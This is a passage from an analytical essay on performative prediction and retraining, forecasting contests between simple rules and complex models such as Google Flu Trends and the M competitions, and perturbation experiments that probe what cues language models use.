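Perdomo and colleagues also found that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In one example, the loss is linear, yθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and every outcome y equal to εθ. When θ is positive, the outcomes are too, so retraining chooses θ = −1 to minimize the loss. The outcomes then turn negative, and the best choice becomes θ = 1. Because the loss has no curvature, retraining jumps between the two extremes forever, however small ε is.

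Even when retraining settles, it may not settle on the best model. Let the variance of the shop's sales also grow by θ, from a base of σ². Retraining still ends at 20, since the best fit under squared error depends only on the average. The performative risk, though, is now

PR(θ) = σ² + θ + (10 − 0.5θ)².

This equals σ² + 20 at the stable point, but its lowest value is σ² + 19, at θ = 18. A shop that forecasts 18 will sell 19 on average, so its forecast is consistently a little low, but it gains overall because the lower forecast makes sales steadier. A new employee who kept retraining the model on the sales records would raise the forecast to 19, then to 19.5, and eventually back to 20.

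Perdomo and colleagues proved that the gap between the stable and optimal points is at most 2Lε/μ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so the gap is small when the response is weak. But people do not always want low performative risk. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) describes accuracy as "a paradoxical notion" once predictions determine what is done to people. A medical prediction, for instance, can be both accurate and harmful. Developers can instead choose a loss that rewards good outcomes, but then they have to specify which outcomes are good.

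### When the world also moves

So far the model has been the only cause of change. Lee and Zrnic write the data at round t as a mixture,

D<sub>t</sub>(θ) = (1 − α<sub>t</sub>)D(θ) + α<sub>t</sub>P<sub>t</sub>,

where P<sub>t</sub> is a distribution that the model doesn't affect and α<sub>t</sub> is its share of the data, between 0 and 1. The condition for retraining to keep closing in on the stable point becomes

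ε < μ/((1 − α)β),

where α is the smallest outside share in any round. This is easier to meet, because only part of the data now responds to the model. The drawback is that the stable point moves whenever P<sub>t</sub> does.

Suppose half the data for the shop whose forecasts grew without limit comes from customers who ignore shelf space and buy 10 on average. The overall average is then half of (10 + 1.2θ) plus half of 10, or 10 + 0.6θ, and retraining settles at 25. If the customers who ignore shelf space start to buy 14, the overall average becomes 12 + 0.6θ and the stable point moves to 30. A change of 4 in half of the data moves the stable point by 5 because the other customers buy more as the forecasts rise.

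If the inattentive customers' average rises by 4 every round, the retrained forecast ends up trailing the current stable point by 12.5 and never catches up. If all the customers were inattentive, the forecast would trail by only 4. Feedback can therefore make a model slower to adapt to changes it did not cause, even when the condition for convergence holds.

Lee and Zrnic measure this kind of failure by regret, the total extra loss compared with always using the current stable point. They ran simulations based on the credit records of 30,000 people, in which borrowers adjusted the features they could change to improve their scores. Giving the outside group a larger share of the data made retraining worse when that group changed at random every round, and better when it stayed the same. Both results match the theory. The borrowers' behaviour came from a formula, as it did in the credit simulations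 of Perdomo and colleagues, so neither study measures how strongly real borrowers respond. Lee and Zrnic call their assumptions "still fairly restrictive".

### How well the assumptions fit

The theorems assume that a small change in the model has a small effect on the data. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) object that institutions often act on a cutoff. For example, schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo report that in Wisconsin's public schools, the likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

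This may be less of a problem in a large population. An individual student's prospects jump at the cutoff, but a small change in the model moves only the students closest to the cutoff across it, so the data for a whole state may still change gradually. The assumption is less likely to hold where many people have almost the same score or where one decision covers everybody.

Perdomo and colleagues describe an extreme case of the second kind. The model is a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if that number is below ½ and 0 otherwise. There is no stable point, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. When the outcome responds smoothly but strongly to the model (ε above μ/β), computing even one stable model can still be very hard.

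Farina and Perdomo get around both difficulties by letting the developer pick at random from several models. They use methods that have no regret in a slightly different sense, which is that over many rounds their average loss comes to be no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. They proved that a random mixture of all the models such a method has produced is close to stable, however people respond. One such method is to retrain on all the data so far instead of only the latest. In the extreme case just described, starting from 0, this gives forecasts of 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, which approach ½. Retraining no longer swings between extremes, but the outcomes are still half zeros and half ones, and a forecast near ½ doesn't help predict which will come next.

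The assumption about the loss is harder to defend for modern AI. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck, and the original theorem requires the bowl to curve upward everywhere. Logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights meets this condition, but the loss of a neural network, as a function of its weights, generally doesn't. Farina and Perdomo's guarantees for gradient descent, the standard training method, allow flatter bowls but still require the loss to be convex. None of these convergence results therefore applies directly to a language model trained in the usual way. There is no proof that retraining such a model must settle down, though it might.

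The basic theory also leaves out memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in this theory, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But real applicants who bought a worthless certificate will still have it after employers stop rewarding it, and they may be quicker to look for the next trick. Researchers have extended the theory to data that depend on the whole history of models, and Farina and Perdomo's result covers this case too.

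### Does exploiting a pattern destroy it?

In the theorems, ε is a fixed limit on how strongly the data respond. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that the response depends on how hard an AI system exploits what it has learned. They make this argument in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML.

They define endogenous non-stationarity as the change that occurs when other agents adapt to a deployed policy (a rule for choosing actions) and so alter how the environment behaves or what the system's reward measures. They define the train-test-deploy gap as the systematic difference between a system's performance on historical data and its performance on the data these adaptations produce.

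Their main claim is that the more aggressively a system exploits past patterns, the faster other agents adapt in ways that make those patterns obsolete. They expect the effect to be small for weak systems and larger for more capable ones, which give others stronger reasons to adapt. The agents that adapt may be people, institutions or other AI systems. For example, students may reorganize their studying around an AI tutor, a personnel department may revise its procedures after it adopts a screening tool, and another AI system may retrain.

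The argument is plausible for the college certificate in the earlier example. Hardly anyone will pay for the certificate just to please one small firm, but if every employer uses the same screening program and it rewards the certificate, applicants will value it highly and the college will have a strong incentive to sell it.

Trivedi and colleagues support the claim with examples and citations, not their own experiment. They open with an imagined evening in 2027 when competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings, restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and supposedly full restaurants have empty tables. They also cite real cases, including recommendation systems, pricing algorithms and the stock market's Flash Crash. These are good evidence that people and algorithms respond to one another, but they don't show that harder exploitation brings faster adaptation. Someone could test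 that by varying how hard a system exploits a pattern and measuring how long the pattern lasts. The pricing algorithms fit the claim poorly because they learned to keep prices high, a pattern that can remain profitable for sellers.

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why even a very capable system might fail to predict the adaptations: large deployments create situations with no precedent in the data, people respond to the predictions themselves, and there are too many participants to model. Simon showed that a forecast can allow for its own effect, so the point about people responding is not decisive. The lack of precedent is a better argument, because the methods that find stable or calibrated predictions learn from many rounds of deployment. They help little if the first round does the damage or if people respond differently each time.

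To fix this, Trivedi and colleagues propose changing how developers test AI systems. An ordinary benchmark uses the same test cases whatever the system does. In what they call dynamic evaluation, the system faces other agents that change their strategies in response to its behaviour, so the score measures how they all do together. Designers must decide how the other agents learn, how many steps ahead they reason about one another, and what equilibrium the test should approach. They must also make scores comparable between runs and check the agents against real deployments. Trivedi and colleagues say that no existing test does all of this. In tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, the other parties usually follow a script. Checking the agents against real deployments may be the hardest part, because nobody has seen how people respond to a system before it is deployed.

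Other people's responses can also make a pattern stronger. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video site whose model predicts that a visitor will like a video. The site displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor, who has no reason to prove the model wrong, more likely to watch it.

Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin shows how much accuracy a predictor can gain by changing what it predicts. To illustrate with numbers, suppose two equally large groups of people have a 70% and a 30% chance of some event. If forecasts had no effect, the lowest possible average squared error would be 0.21. But suppose the forecasts are ½ + θ for the first group and ½ − θ for the second, and publishing them raises the first group's chance by 0.2θ and lowers the second's by the same amount. Retraining then settles at θ = 0.25. The forecasts are 75% and 25%, the event happens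 at exactly those rates, and the error falls to 0.1875.

The error falls further, to about 0.183, if the model exaggerates and forecasts 83% and 17%. The true chances are then about 77% and 23%, so the forecasts are miscalibrated, but they have made the outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A developer who saw only the falling error could not tell whether the model had learned more about the two groups or had pushed them further apart.

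## Forecasting contests between simple rules and complex models

Forecasting contests compare simple rules with complex models on outcomes that are soon known, such as next week's flu cases or next month's sales. The forecasts usually have little effect on these outcomes, so the contests mainly test how accurate each method remains when conditions change for reasons unrelated to the forecasts.

### The stable-world principle

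In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) proposes the stable-world principle, which is that complex algorithms "work best in well-defined, stable situations" with plenty of data. His standard examples are chess and Go. He expects simple rules to do as well or better where a situation is ill-defined or can change unexpectedly.

He illustrates this with a parent who must choose between letting a child swim in a river and letting the child climb trees. Among many hundreds of local children, one has had an accident in the river and a dozen have fallen from trees. But yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. A sensible parent would suspect that the river has changed and ignore the old record, even though the updated count of two river accidents and twelve falls still makes the river look safer.

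The principle predicts a winner only if someone can tell beforehand whether a situation is stable. If people call a situation stable because a complex model did well there, no contest can count against the principle. Gigerenzer does commit to calling the flu unstable.

### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from clinics on the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, and publishes each week's figure the following Friday. In 2008 Google's engineers built Google Flu Trends to estimate the figure sooner from search queries. They selected 45 variables from 50 million queries and combined them in a weighted sum. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007, and in a test on 2007 and 2008 its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

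Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that correlation is a poor measure of accuracy. Forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, even though every forecast is 10 too low.

Swine flu broke out in spring 2009, and Flu Trends underestimated it for months. The model had learned that flu is common in winter and rare in summer. Google's engineers had removed some queries, such as those about high-school basketball, that followed the flu season only by coincidence. But they were matching 50 million queries to only 1,152 data points, so other coincidences could easily have survived.

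Google responded by increasing the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated the flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014, then closed it in 2015.

Katsikopoulos, Gigerenzer and their colleagues compared Flu Trends with a rule they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's figure will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Flu Trends.

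That comparison used the CDC's final figures, which aren't available when a forecast is made because some clinics report late. Using the figures the CDC first published, where these exist, the rule beat Flu Trends, with an error of 0.27 against 0.42, but a regression on last week's figure, with two parameters refitted every week, did slightly better than the rule, at 0.24. Gigerenzer's later account gives average percentage errors of 9% for the rule and 20% for Flu Trends, but with the first published figures the rule's error was 13%.

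The two methods also used different data. The rule started each week from the CDC's latest count, while Flu Trends estimated flu from searches. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) combined both kinds of data in a more complex model, a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They trained it on the latest Flu Trends estimate and the preceding three weeks of figures from both sources. Its mean squared error was 44% lower than that of Flu Trends outside the 2012–13 season. In that season, the worst for Flu Trends, the error fell from 5.75 to 0.62. Kandula and Shaman add that Google meant Flu Trends to supplement official surveillance, not replace it.

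The queries themselves contained useful information. *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* tested other models that used only search queries. In 2011–12 their average percentage error was 9.8%, compared with 33.1% for Flu Trends. In the swine flu season of 2009–10, however, all the models had errors of about 15%.

### How Google's own changes may have misled the model

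Google may have contributed to the overestimates by changing its search engine. It reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it had begun showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Researchers argued in 2014 that these changes altered what people searched for. Someone who looked up the flu might follow a suggestion to search for treatments, which would increase flu-related queries without any increase in flu cases. The researchers found that searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold closely tracked the errors of Flu Trends.

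Google's engineers blamed the model's overestimates on news reports that led healthy people to look up the flu. The critics replied that a single season's panic could not explain more than two years of overestimates. Both causes may have contributed, but Google never published the search queries the model used, so outsiders could not measure how much each cause mattered.

On either account, the cues' validity changed while the model kept using them as before. The changes to search were an exogenous shift because using Flu Trends did not cause them, even though the same company made both products.

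### Simplicity or adaptability

Castle (2021), an Oxford econometrician, accepts in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* that the last-value rule beat Flu Trends, but argues that it won because it adapts quickly, not because it is simple. A forecast that never changes is even simpler, but is usually useless for predicting the level of a variable.

Her main argument concerns an unforeseen jump in the average. A model fitted to the old data keeps making the same error until someone updates it. The last-value rule makes that error only once, because its next forecast starts from the new level. But the rule also copies the random variation in the last observation, which doubles the variance of its errors when the average has not changed.

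Suppose flu accounts for 2% of doctor visits on average, and random variation from week to week has a variance of 0.09. A model that has learned the average has an expected squared error of 0.09, while the last-value rule has 0.18. Then the average jumps to 3%. The model's expected squared error rises to 1.09 and stays there until someone updates the model. The rule's error is 1.18 in the first week and 0.18 after that.

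More generally, suppose a jump of size d comes every T weeks, the random variation has variance σ², and developers correct the model after it has been wrong for k weeks. The last-value rule then has the lower total squared error if

(k − 1)d² > Tσ².

If the average jumps by 1 point, the variance is 0.09 and the model is wrong for five weeks before each correction, the rule does better when jumps come more often than about every 44 weeks. If the model is wrong for only one week, the rule never does better, however often the average jumps. So whether a world is stable enough for the fitted model depends partly on how quickly developers update the model. The calculation doesn't depend on how complex the model is, which supports Castle's view.

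The last-value rule also fails when an epidemic grows exponentially. If weekly cases go from 100 to 200, 400 and 800, the rule forecasts 100, 200 and 400 for the last three weeks, half the true number each time. It cannot use seasonal information either. For example, Castle cites evidence that unusually high flu levels at Thanksgiving tend to come before a bad winter.

In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues answer that adaptability is a property of a single model, whereas ecological rationality is about choosing the right model for a situation. They agree that researchers should study how simplicity and adaptability are related. They also propose a second rule, trend-recency, which assumes that the latest change will repeat:

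forecast = last value + (last value − the value before it).

In the exponential growth example, this forecasts 300 when the true value is 400 and 600 when it is 800, so it is too low by a quarter instead of a half. It made little difference on the CDC's flu data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tried adding anything from none to all of the latest change, and the mean absolute error stayed between 0.172 and 0.198 points.

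The reply is right that adaptability alone doesn't tell a forecaster which model to choose, since responding quickly to random variation is a weakness in a stable world. But the theory still needs to include which property of a model suits an unstable world, and Castle's answer, adaptability, fits the flu evidence better than simplicity does. The regression that did best with first published figures was slightly more complex than the last-value rule and used the same recent observation.

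They also disagreed about overfitting, which is learning coincidences in the training data. Castle argues that strict statistical tests can control it even in huge models. If 10,000 irrelevant variables each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing a test, only one will pass on average. But if 50 million irrelevant queries took the same test, an average of 5,000 would pass. Katsikopoulos and colleagues object that cutting 50 million queries to 45 did not keep Flu Trends from failing, and that no such test protects against an unexpected shock. A real relation can pass even a strict test and then change later.

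### Customers and investments

Shops and airlines often want to know which past customers will buy again. The hiatus rule predicts that a customer will return if they have bought something within a set period, such as the nine months that managers at an airline and a clothing firm used. In 2008, Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim compared this rule with a Pareto model, which estimates from past purchases how often customers buy and how soon they drop out. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that the rule made wrong predictions for 23% of the airline's customers and the model for 27%. For the clothing firm, the error rates were 17% and 25%, and at an online CD retailer the two methods tied.

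The managers based the nine-month cutoff on experience with their own customers, so the rule already suited its environment before the contest began. Gigerenzer reports that in later comparisons with stronger models, across 27 retail businesses, the recency rule was as accurate as random forests and logistic regression, but not more accurate. A manager might still prefer the rule because it needs less data and is easy to explain.

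Equal division is a similar rule for investors, who put the same amount into each of N assets. It is usually compared with Harry Markowitz's method, which calculates the best balance of risk and return. With 25 assets, that method requires estimates of 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, which measure how pairs of assets move together. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 optimizing methods with equal division on seven data sets and found that none was consistently better than equal division. According to Informa Connect, a conference organizer, Gigerenzer said in a talk that equal division made more money than Markowitz's method in six of seven tests.

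DeMiguel and his colleagues estimated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division across 25 assets. They assumed that returns behave the same way throughout that period. Equal division can therefore win even in a perfectly stable world if data are scarce, so we can learn little about change from its success.

### The M competitions

Ben Taieb and Taylor object in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting* that the flu comparison covers only one series, too little for general conclusions. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organized much larger comparisons. In 1979 he and Michèle Hibon found that simple methods predicted 111 series better than complex ones did. Statisticians who commented on the paper were sceptical, so he began the M competitions, open contests in which critics could enter their own methods.

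The fourth, M4, compared 61 methods on 100,000 series in 2018. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite it as further support for simple methods, while Castle cites its winner as proof that highly complex models can do better. The results give some support to both views. The winning entry, by Slawek Smyl, combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a standard method that averages past values, giving recent ones more weight. But none of the six entries that used only machine learning beat a plain average of three smoothing methods.

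Ben Taieb and Taylor note that top entries in M4 were global models, which are single models trained on many series at once. A global model can be more complex with less risk of overfitting because it is trained on far more data. For example, a model trained on many regions could learn how epidemics usually develop and apply this to a region where one has just begun.

Complex models did even better in M5, a 2020 contest in which teams forecast daily sales at Walmart. The winner used boosted decision trees, a method that builds many small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The winner beat the best standard benchmark by more than 20%, though fewer than one team in ten beat that benchmark.

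M6 moved to financial markets in 2022 and ran in real time. Each month, teams estimated how 100 stocks and funds would rank against one another. Most teams failed to beat a benchmark that gave every asset the same chance of each rank. This pattern fits the stable-world principle quite well, because shop sales have strong weekly and yearly cycles, while traders quickly remove most regularities they can find in prices.

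### Flu forecasting after Flu Trends

Several later contests have used the last-value rule as a benchmark for flu forecasts. In one that Gigerenzer describes, a neural network, a random forest and two regression models all failed to beat it in forecasts one or two weeks ahead. Three or four weeks ahead, the neural network was the most accurate. Another study covered February 2021 to May 2022, when COVID-19 had disrupted the usual pattern of flu. Exponential smoothing did best, and none of the more complex models consistently beat the last-value rule.

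The CDC runs a contest called FluSight, in which teams submit forecasts each week before anyone knows the outcome. The baseline forecast repeats last week's number of hospital admissions, with a range around it based on earlier week-to-week changes. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found that 6 of 23 models beat this baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second.

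The CDC also combines the teams' forecasts by taking their median. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) scores this median over the three seasons from 2022 to 2025. The score penalizes ranges that are too wide or that miss the outcome. In national forecasts, the last-value baseline scored 36% to 78% worse than the median.

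Frutos and colleagues then tried to improve the combination by giving more weight to teams that had recently done well. In every season some weighted versions beat the plain median, but not always the same ones. A version that based its weights on the previous six weeks did better than the plain median in the first two seasons and worse in the third, when admissions had several peaks and changed quickly. In 2022–23 the weighted averages of national forecasts had scores more than twice as bad as the plain median's, and worse even than the last-value baseline's. Frutos and colleagues suggest keeping the plain median for now. The most dependable forecast therefore used complex models but combined them with a simple rule, much like equal division.

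Google has since returned to disease forecasting with a system that uses a language model to write forecasting programs, test them and improve the best ones. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that the system's forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in 2024–25 had an average error score of 26, against 29 for the CDC's combined forecast. The system made its forecasts after the season had ended.

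In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) traced the advantage to corrected data. Hospitals often revise their counts, and Google's programs had the revised numbers, while the CDC's teams had worked with the originals. The two forecasts were equally accurate when the latest count had changed by no more than 1%, but Google's score was 31% better when the count had changed by more than 25%. Nine of the 1,430 cases accounted for a fifth of the total advantage.

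A revised version of Google's system then competed in real time in 2025–26 and ranked first for all three diseases it forecast. Bracher and Funk accept this result but warn that rankings can change a good deal from season to season.

These results count against the stronger form of Gigerenzer's principle, that simple rules do at least as well as complex ones in unstable situations. He chose flu as an example of such a situation, and complex models now beat the last-value rule at forecasting it in real time. The results don't contradict the narrower claim that a model that relies on old relationships can do badly after a shift if it isn't corrected. The newer systems avoid much of this problem because they get new hospital counts every week.

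### Foundation models for time series

Time-series foundation models extend the idea of a global model. Developers train one large model on many series from different fields, and it then forecasts a new series from that series' recent history. Forecasting without first adjusting the model to the new series is called zero-shot forecasting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three foundation models had lower errors on the GIFT-Eval benchmark than every statistical or neural baseline in its comparison.

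*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compared foundation models with four older methods on 30 data sets. The table shows each method's average error, scaled so that series with different units are comparable.

| Method | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt, small (foundation model) | 0.88 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base (foundation model) | 0.90 |
| Last value | 1.41 |
| Lag-Llama (foundation model) | 1.53 |
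| ARIMA | 1.64 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.71 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 2.43 |

The last-value rule had a lower average error than the three other older methods, including ARIMA, which predicts from recent values and recent errors, but a few difficult data sets dominate these averages. ARIMA was the best of the four on 11 data sets, and the last-value rule was the best on 7. XGBoost did badly on series with a trend because its trees cannot predict values beyond the range they were trained on. It is a complex method that adapts poorly, which is consistent with Castle's argument. The better foundation models are also complex but seem to adapt well.

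*Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) reported a similar result for business records. It tested forecasts of how often one step follows another in processes such as hospital billing. Most foundation models beat the baselines, including a rule that repeats the value from one season earlier. Some smaller, older models did worse than the baselines on one data set.

It's less clear that foundation models do well because they can handle change. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) found in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* that zero-shot accuracy depended heavily on the fields a model had trained on. Even after further training on the new series, the large models were not consistently much better than small ones built for the task. Ecological rationality would predict both findings.

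A foundation model may also have trained on the test series, or on related series from the same period. For example, a model trained on data showing that sales in other shops fell in the spring of 2020 would have an unfair advantage in forecasting another shop's sales for that period. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) examines this kind of leakage.

The benchmark results count against any general preference for simple rules. They are weaker evidence about the stable-world principle, because the benchmarks average results across steady series, such as road traffic, and erratic ones, such as exchange rates. A better test would rank the series by how much they changed after the forecast date, then check whether the foundation models' advantage shrank among those that changed most. Forecasters would have to make their predictions in real time to rule out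 leakage.

### Language models that forecast events

Language models can also forecast events that are uncertain in Gigerenzer's sense, such as whether a government will fall before the end of the year. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) finds no firm evidence that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialized models do. The advantage of language models is that they can search for evidence, use other programs and revise a forecast as they go.

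*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes one such system. A coordinating model drafts a forecast and starts searches for specific evidence, while a critic looks for gaps. The search ends when further research seems unlikely to change the answer. Other models then turn the evidence into a probability.

A fair test of a language model's forecasts has to use events that happen after the model's training data end, or the model may remember the outcome. Even then, a search can turn up a page written or edited after the event, much as revised hospital counts helped Google's COVID-19 forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, avoids both problems by asking about events that have not yet happened. In October 2025 its expert human forecasters were still somewhat more accurate than the best language model, but developers have since released much stronger models.

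A test of the stable-world principle should compare complex models with simple rules such as "nothing will change" or "use the past frequency". Even a clear win over human experts would not refute the principle, because the experts are not using a simple rule. If governments of a certain kind fall in 2% of months, always forecasting 2% will look accurate in most months and fail in the rare month when a government falls. A language model that reads the news could do much better in that month. If it did so regularly, in forecasts made before the event, this would be strong evidence against the claim that complex models predict poorly in unstable worlds.

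## Experiments that alter the cues language models use

A forecasting contest measures how often a model is right, but not which cues it relies on. To find that out, researchers take a problem that a model usually solves, change one feature and ask again. Some changes should make no difference, such as a new name for the person in an arithmetic problem. Others should change the answer, such as a new condition in a question about probability. If the answer changes in the first case or stays the same in the second, the model was probably relying on something other than the substance of the problem. (Researchers use the same design to test whether models favour prose written by AI.)

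An ordinary test can't show whether an assessor relies on surface or substance, because the two usually go together. While the college in the earlier example still held its examination, an assessor who looked only at the certificate and one who looked at applicants' skills would often have picked the same people. An experimenter could tell them apart by adding the certificate to a weak application. In terms of Brunswik's lens model, this experiment measures cue use directly, whereas an accuracy score depends on both cue use and cue validity.

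### What a language model absorbs from text

Text contains much information about which things go together in everyday life, and language models learn some of it. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) used this to study people in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*. They call their method Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference (ERMI).

The researchers first asked Claude 2, an early model from the AI company Anthropic, to name pairs of everyday quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then fill in plausible values. This gave them about 10,000 tasks in which one number predicts another. They made similar sets of tasks that involved sorting things into categories and choosing between two options. About 75% of the relationships between numbers were straight lines, most of them rising and starting near zero.

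Next they trained a separate neural network on these tasks. After training, it could learn a new task from a few examples without any change to its weights. Its training data contained no human choices. The researchers then compared its answers with people's in 15 experiments.

The network resembled people in many ways. It learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, and it had trouble with the same kinds of categories. When people chose between options with two features each, the network explained the choices of about 73% of them better than four other models did. Its advantage was much smaller in one of the category experiments, where the network best explained 43% of participants and an older psychological model best explained 41%.

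The network also reproduced two familiar heuristics. After training on tasks whose features had a clear order of importance, it relied mostly on one feature, like take-the-best. After training on tasks whose features all pointed the same way, it weighted them about equally, like tallying. But the researchers had told Claude to build these structures into the tasks, so the results show that the network adapted to them, not that they are common in everyday life.

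The study shows that Claude could reproduce some of the statistical structure of real tasks, which the researchers checked against real data, including 60 regression problems. Claude may also have drawn on published psychology experiments, since the prompts said that a psychologist wanted to run one. The main finding is about people, whose choices resemble those of a learner adapted to tasks like these. This does not imply that language models judge as people do. Language models did worse than the network when Jagadish and colleagues used them directly to predict human choices. The study also did not test what a language model does when a familiar pattern no longer holds.

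### Common and rare versions of the same task

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, predicted where such patterns would cause language models to make errors. Because these models first learn to predict the next word of internet text, McCoy's group expected them to do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, and worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text.

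A shift cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common on the internet and a shift of 12 is rare, but they are equally hard to decode. In another pair of tasks, the models had to form an acronym from either the first or the second letters of the words in a list. The five models tested in 2023 did much better on the common version of at least some of these tasks.

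OpenAI then released o1, which it had trained to reason step by step before answering. In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the gap had almost gone. With acronyms, o1 scored 100% on first letters and 99.9% on second letters. Scores this high could hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

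Leaning towards probable text may be a sensible default. Suppose a model's attempt at decoding favours an odd message over an ordinary one by 10 to 1, but the ordinary message is 20 times as common in typical text. Together these give odds of 2 to 1 for the ordinary message. That makes it the better guess for the messages people usually send, though not when an experimenter has picked odd messages on purpose. However, a cipher has only one correct solution, so a model that decoded each letter reliably would not need to consider how common the message is.

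### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known experiment of this kind, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, and wrote 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, while the drop for OpenAI's GPT-4o was negligible.

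Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses to math problems that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

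Critics found simpler explanations for part of the drop. Mirzadeh's group had thought it notable that a model's score varied from one set of 100 questions to the next, but ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* showed that chance alone would produce such variation. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation of its score is

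√(100 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 2.2 questions.

Scores between about 91 and 99 are then unremarkable, and GPT-4o's ranged from about 91 to 98.

At least one question was also harder in its new version. The original involved 62 toys and the new version 100 to 500, and small models make more mistakes with larger numbers. The ICLR Blogposts article estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the new numbers, but 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. If the other questions changed in the same way, arithmetic mistakes would explain most of that model's drop.

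In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant drop in only eight. They confirmed that the new questions contained larger numbers overall. When they adjusted for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data. The 12 models without a significant drop may still have had a real one of a few points, which is hard to detect with only 100 original questions. The models were all fairly small and old.

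*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested newer models with irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest drops in the original study. Apple had not released its clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. At first, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had drops much like those in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 of 945 passed. For example, a discount on purchases of 50 or more passed because it did not apply to the quantity in the question, but a remark that the same bags had held 8 kilograms last season failed. On questions whose clauses passed, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero.

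The drop also vanished for the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple published its study, so the choice of clauses must explain this result, rather than better models. But a language model chose the clauses, and it may have kept those that language models easily ignore. A second check by Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, again with no clear drop, though the two models' judgments about which clauses were irrelevant often differed.

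The kiwi problem shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a fair question. Small kiwis still count, so the correct answer is 190, but a reader might reasonably wonder why anyone would mention them if they didn't matter. Giving the same questions to people would help settle whether subtracting the small kiwis is a natural interpretation or a mistake, but the post reports tests only on models.

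### Changes that call for a different method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) made small changes that, unlike the kiwi clause, should alter the answer. It took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set drawn from American high-school competitions, and rewrote each in two ways. The "simple" version needs the same method as the original, while the "hard" version looks almost the same but needs a different method.

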